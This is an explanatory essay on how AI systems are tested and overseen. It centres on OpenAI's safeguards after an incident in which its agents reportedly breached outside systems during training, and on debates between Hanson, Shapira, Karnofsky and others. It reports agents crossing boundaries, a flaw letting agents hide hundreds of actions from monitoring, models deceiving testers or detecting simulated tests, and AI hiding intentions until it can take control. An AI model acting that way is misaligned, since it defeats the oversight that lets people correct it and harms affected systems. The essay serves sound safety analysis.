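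| Change | Status by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| No live internet access during frontier training | In force since 1 October |
| Monitoring of models' reasoning and actions | Required since August for the most capable models' evaluations that use tools, and now also covers all internal deployments with tools |
| A pause after a severe alert unless staff can rule out danger within 30 minutes | Announced in August |
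| Automatic shutdown | In development in August, with improvements to shutdown systems before training resumed |
| Training models to stop when a task is broken | Under way since August |
| A safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and from there to customers | In force, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) |
| Independent assessments inside OpenAI | Agreements with four organisations, with reports still to come |

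Cutting off the internet is the clearest improvement because it doesn't rely on an agent's restraint. Agents use stored copies of web pages instead of live websites. But Engadget reports that OpenAI considers live access unnecessary for training and "most evaluation", so some evaluations may still use it. Stored pages also can't reproduce everything an agent will meet in use, and a capable model may recognise them as part of a test.

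Most evidence that the repairs work comes from OpenAI. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported several weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

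The new assessments should give outsiders a better view of OpenAI's models and safeguards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine both alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. METR's August investigation excluded OpenAI's remedies, so this would be METR's first assessment since the incident to test the company's monitoring during a major training run.

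## Whether AI is tested differently, and what follows for risk

Most of OpenAI's remedies after the Hugging Face attack, such as closer monitoring and outside inspection, would be familiar to engineers at a web company or an aircraft maker. AI developers have also adopted regression tests, A/B tests, staged rollouts and rollbacks from ordinary software. But these methods work well only under certain conditions, some of which AI models meet poorly.

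| Condition | Ordinary software | Physical goods | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written specification | Can be detailed, though often incomplete | Drawings, tolerances and legal limits | General rules of conduct, with few details for particular situations |
| Test oracle | Often a known answer or a crash | Usually a measurement, such as a car's exhaust | Sometimes a known answer, often the judgement of a person or another model |
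| Repeatability | High, apart from flaky tests | Fairly high, though parts vary and age | Low for single answers, so testers compare rates |
| Effect of one change on the rest | Often limited to code that depends on it | Usually limited to connected parts | Further training can change any behaviour |
| Precision of repair | An engineer can correct one line | A mechanic can replace one part | Training and instructions make a behaviour rarer but seldom impossible |
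| Visibility in use | Good for crashes and delays, poor for silent errors | Poor without inspections or accident records | Fairly good for replies from the developer's servers, poor for their effects, often none for downloaded copies |
| Recall | Minutes or days if the maker can reach the software | Often years | About a day on the developer's servers, impossible for downloaded copies |
| Danger of the test itself | Low if the test can't reach live systems | Engineers can usually calculate and contain it | Grows with the model's abilities, which testers don't yet fully know |

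An AI model that runs on its developer's own servers is about as easy to recall as ordinary software and far easier to recall than an airbag, but it is harder to specify and repair than either.

A fast rollback can make up for weak testing only if someone notices the fault. Suppose tests before release miss 30% of serious faults, monitoring detects half of those in time, and a rollback then works in 95% of cases. About 16% of serious faults would do their full damage. Making rollbacks work every time would reduce that only to 15%, while detecting 90% of the missed faults in time would reduce it to about 4%.

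### Three layers of an AI product

Much of an AI product is ordinary code. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides such products into three layers and examines which tests still work in each. For example, the online shop might add an assistant that answers customers' questions about delivery.

The outer layer, or system shell, receives the question, looks up the order and tries again if a connection fails. The same order number should always return the same record, so unit, integration and stress tests work as they do in any other program.

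The middle layer, prompt orchestration, assembles the text the model reads, including the system prompt, the customer's question, the order record and the conversation so far. Engineers can check exactly whether this text contains the right record. They can't check the reply against a single correct sentence, since "Your parcel arrives on Tuesday" and "Expect it on Tuesday" are both right. Ma and colleagues suggest having a language model score the reply, measuring how close it is in meaning to a good one, or generating several replies and choosing the best. These methods are less reliable than checking against a known answer, because a judging model can be biased or inconsistent, and a reply that wrongly says Thursday could score almost as well on similarity as one that says Tuesday.

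Regression tests also need a new form. In one example, testers give a model 100 descriptions of the same programming task, such as "sort a list" and "arrange list elements in order", and expect working code at least 95% of the time. If the results were independent, a model with a true success rate of exactly 95% would still fail this test about 38% of the time. A model that got 95 right could have a true rate from about 89% to 98%, so a drop from 96 to 94 after a change gives an engineer very little evidence that the model got worse.

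The inner layer is the model and the service that runs it, and ordinary tests suit it least. Since code coverage reveals little about a neural network, researchers have tried to measure how many of its artificial neurons the tests activate. According to Ma and colleagues, such measures are often only weakly related to actual faults. When nobody knows the right answer, testers can use metamorphic testing, which compares the model's answers with one another. For example, the shop's assistant should quote the same charge however the customer words the question, and a heavier parcel shouldn't cost less to send. But people often have to work out these relations themselves, and a model that always makes the same mistake can pass.

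A fault in one layer can also show up in another. A formatting error in the shell can corrupt the prompt and lead to a strange answer, and an engineer who looks only at the answer may blame the model. Claude Code's missing reasoning came from the shell in this way. However, no test of the shell could have found GPT-4o's flattery.

The difficulty is partly due to a division among researchers. Software engineers mostly test whether an AI product works, while AI security researchers study attacks, leaks of private data and bias, usually in the model alone, and give the middle layer comparatively little attention. Most research also stops at release, although companies keep changing prompts, models and data afterwards. Ma and colleagues warn that without standard regression tests across many tasks, developers often discover a loss of ability only weeks or months after release. They propose continuous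 monitoring and a common format for messages between AI agents, which would let engineers replay what happened and more easily find the cause of a known fault.

### Hanson's case for ordinary testing

Hanson (2023), in *AI risk, again*, answers people who feared that a model like ChatGPT might have killed everyone. His case for relying on ordinary testing has three main premises:

- The owners of AI systems want them to behave well.
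- Companies already test and monitor large computer systems as a matter of routine, and can afford to.
- The change to an economy dominated by AI will take about ten years.

If all three are true, companies should notice misbehaving AI in time to correct it. The ten-year figure comes from economic history. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (Shapira, 2023) quotes Hanson's forecast that the world economy, which now doubles about every 15 years, will start to double every few months or faster sometime in the next few centuries. Hanson estimates the length of this transition from earlier ones, such as the beginnings of farming and industry.

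He accepts that a sudden disaster is possible but considers it unlikely, because it requires many things to happen together. One small company would have to find an extremely powerful innovation and keep its competitors from using it. The AI would need to have plans of its own and be able to coordinate its enormous operations. It would also have to grow too fast for anyone to react, or hide its intentions beforehand. If these five conditions were independent and each had a 30% chance, all five would be met about once in 400 cases.

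Shapira replies, in effect, that they aren't independent, because a sufficiently intelligent system could coordinate itself, build its own economy and outdo its competitors. Hanson compares AI to large organisations, which are already far more capable than any individual, yet competition keeps them mostly under control. Shapira thinks we can learn little from this comparison about an AI much more intelligent than any organisation.

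### What owners notice

Companies want AI that their customers will pay for. In the comments under Shapira's essay, a commenter who is apparently Hanson points out that almost every business tracks its revenue in detail, so a firm rapidly losing customers would soon look for the reason. Another commenter, who writes software, replies that companies fix a bug only as far as they can measure what it costs them. They watch payment and registration pages closely and other parts much less. Customers may also stay with a faulty product because switching is expensive or there are few alternatives.

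Tracking revenue is a good way to detect faults that customers dislike. It would not have alerted OpenAI to GPT-4o's flattery, which users liked, and it is unlikely to reveal harm to people outside the company's market. As the second commenter notes, it also would not reveal an AI that behaved well until it had a chance to take control.

Another commenter, on Hanson's original post, doubted that companies test even ordinary software as well as he assumes. Heartbleed, a flaw in a program that much of the internet used for encryption, went unnoticed for about two years. Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used program for recording events, went unnoticed for about seven years, through many new versions. Both affected critical systems, and criminals used Log4Shell in ransomware attacks on several governments.

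Heartbleed, like CrowdStrike's error, made a program read past the end of its data. But a server with Heartbleed kept working instead of crashing, and sent the extra data to whoever had asked for it. Its millions of users couldn't see the fault, so their number didn't help anyone find it.

People did find both flaws and the internet survived, as Hanson could reply, but seven years is most of the decade he allows for the transition. An AI agent might also look for ways to avoid discovery, which a forgotten flaw in a program can't do.

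### Karnofsky's four reasons to doubt a good result

Tests for a fault may give falsely reassuring results. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky (2022) wishes that AI safety research were more like car safety research. Carmakers crash-test cars, drivers try them in light traffic, and the worst outcome is usually a few accidents followed by a recall. He gives four reasons why AI may be harder to test.

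If a developer changes a model's training and then finds fewer cases of deception, the model may have become more honest, or it may have become better at deceiving people or at judging when they would catch it. Similarly, the champion cyclist Lance Armstrong seemed unusually clean while he was running a sophisticated doping operation.

A passed test is much less informative if the model may be concealing a fault. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having a dangerous fault, and a model without the fault always passes. If the fault is an ordinary one and the test catches 90% of such cases, a pass lowers that chance to about 2%. If the fault includes concealment and the test catches only 10% of such cases, a pass lowers it only to about 18%.

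An AI might behave well only while people can still shut it down, much as two of King Lear's daughters flattered him until he gave them his kingdom, then turned on him. Karnofsky contrasts this with the Volkswagen case, in which researchers could test the cars on the road. Nobody can safely give an AI a real opportunity to take control of the world to see what it does. Developers can simulate the opportunity, but the result may mislead them if the model detects the simulation.

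Karnofsky compares early AI safety research to studying human medicine with only laboratory mice. In 2022 he thought models weren't yet capable of the deception he feared, so researchers had little to study. He expected this problem to be temporary, but worried that by the time such models existed, companies would be developing and using AI too quickly to study them properly. Researchers now have more to study, since models such as o3 and GPT-6.1 Astra have shown deceptive behaviour in tests.

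The last problem is that methods that work on AI of roughly human ability might fail without warning on far more capable systems. Such systems might coordinate perfectly with one another or reason in ways no person could follow. Karnofsky compares this to preparing for first contact with extraterrestrials. He isn't confident either way about how likely it is, and no test of present models can settle the question.

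The Armstrong and Lear problems don't require AI far beyond human ability. A model only has to behave differently when it expects people to check or stop it. The evidence on whether models do this is mixed. Researchers may be able to reduce both problems by checking a random sample of a model's work in much more depth than the model can predict.

Engineers usually build something, see what goes wrong and try again. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, expects people to survive if this works for AI, so he thinks researchers should prepare for cases in which it doesn't, such as a fault that nobody notices or a failure too fast to correct. His argument is mainly about where to direct research effort, and it holds even if such cases are fairly unlikely.

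### How much time there will be

Ten years would give testers many chances to find a fault. OpenAI recently released a new Astra model 75 days after the previous one. At that pace, a developer would release about 49 versions in ten years, and each would go through tests and be in use for weeks before the next one arrived.

Shapira asks what justifies applying past economic trends to AI. He argues that people trying to predict whether a 100-megaton bomb on New York would cause human extinction would have to work out the bomb's effects, and that the history of economic growth wouldn't help them. Three earlier transitions are also very little data for predicting a fourth. Shapira expects AI to cross a threshold near human ability and then improve too fast for anyone to control.

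The commenter, apparently Hanson, objects that Shapira offers no other basis for estimating the speed and only appeals to uncertainty. His stronger objection is that Shapira can't use the AI's superintelligence to explain why its owners failed to notice its early growth, because it wasn't yet superintelligent then.

Another commenter replied in 2023 that developers had no good measures of dangerous abilities and no way to stop a training run automatically. OpenAI's capability tests and its work on automatic shutdown have made that reply partly out of date. But OpenAI's staff let the test that led to the Hugging Face attack continue after a warning, even though the agents were far from superintelligent.

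The ten years in Hanson's forecast might be plenty of time at the beginning of the transition but far too little near the end, unless AI speeds up testing and repair as much as everything else. An economy that doubled every three months would grow 60 times as fast as one that doubles every 15 years. At that rate, the seven weeks between the first harmful change to Claude Code and Anthropic's post-mortem would bring as much growth as eight years do today.

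In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson put human-level AI at least a century away and thought it too early for much work on its risks. He compared such work to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war. He said most innovation consists of many small improvements, so he expected a good deal of warning before advanced AI arrived. He also thought people usually do useful work on future problems once they have concrete designs to examine. By 2026, people had such designs in AI agents, which had already broken into other companies' systems, so his reasoning now supports much more preparation than it did in 2019.

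In *Is an AI Bubble Bursting?*, an autumn 2026 conversation with the author Robert Wright, Shapira says AI is now doing so much AI research that he no longer expects another long slump in the field. One chapter is titled "A foom in slow motion", where "foom" is slang for an AI's explosive growth in power. A slow foom would give testers more time than the sudden change Shapira described in 2023, although automated research could speed it up. In *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift*, another conversation that autumn, Shapira and Wright discussed the recent break-ins and the end of "alignment by default", the hope that AI will turn out well-behaved without special effort.

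### Slow adoption and ordinary safety engineering

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect ordinary methods to limit harm, but for different reasons. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. A new model can appear suddenly, but companies still have to build products with it and people have to change how they work. A study they cite found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

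Adoption is slowest where mistakes have the worst consequences. Driverless cars took more than two decades to develop because companies had to make each stage safe before expanding. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this gradual process to expose an AI that takes instructions too literally. A robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might steal them or ignore traffic laws, and its owner would switch it off long before trusting it with anything important.

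This argument is weaker for an AI that behaves badly only after it has gained power, because such a system would pass the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem, though an important one. Developers can examine a model's internal activity and use other AI to detect deception. They can also give a system only the permissions it needs, make its actions reversible and stop it automatically when it crosses a limit.

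Narayanan and Kapoor look to defences outside the model rather than relying mainly on its good behaviour. A model often can't distinguish a user who wants a persuasive email to sell something from one who wants it to steal a password. Email filters, secure browsers and trained staff therefore have to stop much of the fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that strengthening these defences would also protect people from an AI that misbehaves on its own.

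Narayanan and Kapoor also expect market forces to help. Among driverless car companies, the cautious Waymo leads, while Cruise and Uber's driverless unit, which took more risks, failed. They think safety partly explains the difference, though a few companies are a small sample. They contrast this with social media, where market pressure has done less to prevent harm because harm is much harder to trace to a company's product than it is in a car crash.

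Their essay describes what they consider the median outcome and leaves out military AI. They acknowledge that competition could lead companies to neglect safety and that adoption might outpace regulators. They also acknowledge that a company could be so large that its failure would cause a catastrophe before customers or courts could punish it, for example if its AI agent controlled almost every consumer device and destroyed people's data. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could help settle the question.

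In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents did harm during development, which exposed a weakness in the argument from slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that the risks of AI come primarily from its deployment, not its development. But hospitals and banks can't prevent an accident in a developer's laboratory by adopting AI cautiously.

In September 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor responded to that year's incidents in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They agree with security specialists that OpenAI took inadequate precautions, and they argue that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But they don't think decades-old security methods will be enough for increasingly capable agents. They want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. They also call for research into better controls, practical tools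 based on existing research, and organisational changes so that companies use them.

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that people could keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They remain cautiously optimistic, but now say plainly that controlling more capable agents isn't a solved problem and that success depends on adequate investment.

The Indian Express's *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* (2026) examines how far the incidents support the claim that AI may become difficult to control. The incidents are good evidence that agents will cross weak boundaries when a task gives them a reason to, but much weaker evidence about well-designed boundaries, because OpenAI had left out several safeguards it already used in its products.

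### Acting on a warning

Noticing a fault prevents harm only if someone then acts. In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, Olson (2026) criticises a popular account that described OpenAI's agents as a civilisation with conspiracies and sacrifices. She thinks such language distracts from the people responsible, who had seen warning signs well before the attack and failed to act on them. This partly supports Hanson, because ordinary monitoring detected the problem early. But his argument also depends on companies stopping to investigate when they see warning signs, even if the delay is costly.

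Outsiders can press a company to act only if they know about the problem. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that demanding too much evidence before regulating can make that evidence harder to get. It quotes members of Congress from California who opposed an AI bill because there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Companies can keep much of the relevant evidence to themselves unless rules require them to disclose it, as they do for crashes of driverless cars.

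Hanson's advice to wait for concrete problems therefore works better if governments require disclosure early. Disclosure rules are much less burdensome than halting development, and they would be useful whether the danger turned out to be large or small.

### What each position must assume

The positions differ most in what they assume about how visible faults will be, whether people can reverse the damage, and how much time they will have.

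| Position | Visibility | Reversibility | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Tests and monitoring reveal bad behaviour while the system is still weak | Owners can correct or replace a faulty system | About ten years, with most problems appearing early |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Bad systems fail in less important uses first, or developers detect their deception | Outside defences contain the failures that remain | Decades, because adoption is slow |
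| Karnofsky | A dangerous system may appear safe | People may be unable to regain control once they lose it | Possibly too little to study systems of human ability before more capable ones arrive |
| Wentworth | Trials fail to reveal some dangerous faults | Some first failures allow no second attempt | Too little in at least some plausible cases |
| Shapira | Good behaviour before the threshold reveals little about behaviour after it | Human extinction is permanent | Too little to react after the threshold |

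These assumptions aren't equally demanding. Hanson needs his to hold for every fault that could cause a catastrophe, because a single hidden, irreversible one would prove him wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor can tolerate some hidden faults, provided outside defences contain them. Karnofsky and Wentworth need only show that dangerous exceptions are plausible enough to prepare for.

To expect extinction, Shapira has to make the much larger assumption that an AI would become able to defeat all human opposition before anyone stopped it. The Hugging Face attack fell far short of that, since OpenAI could still shut down the whole test once it decided to.
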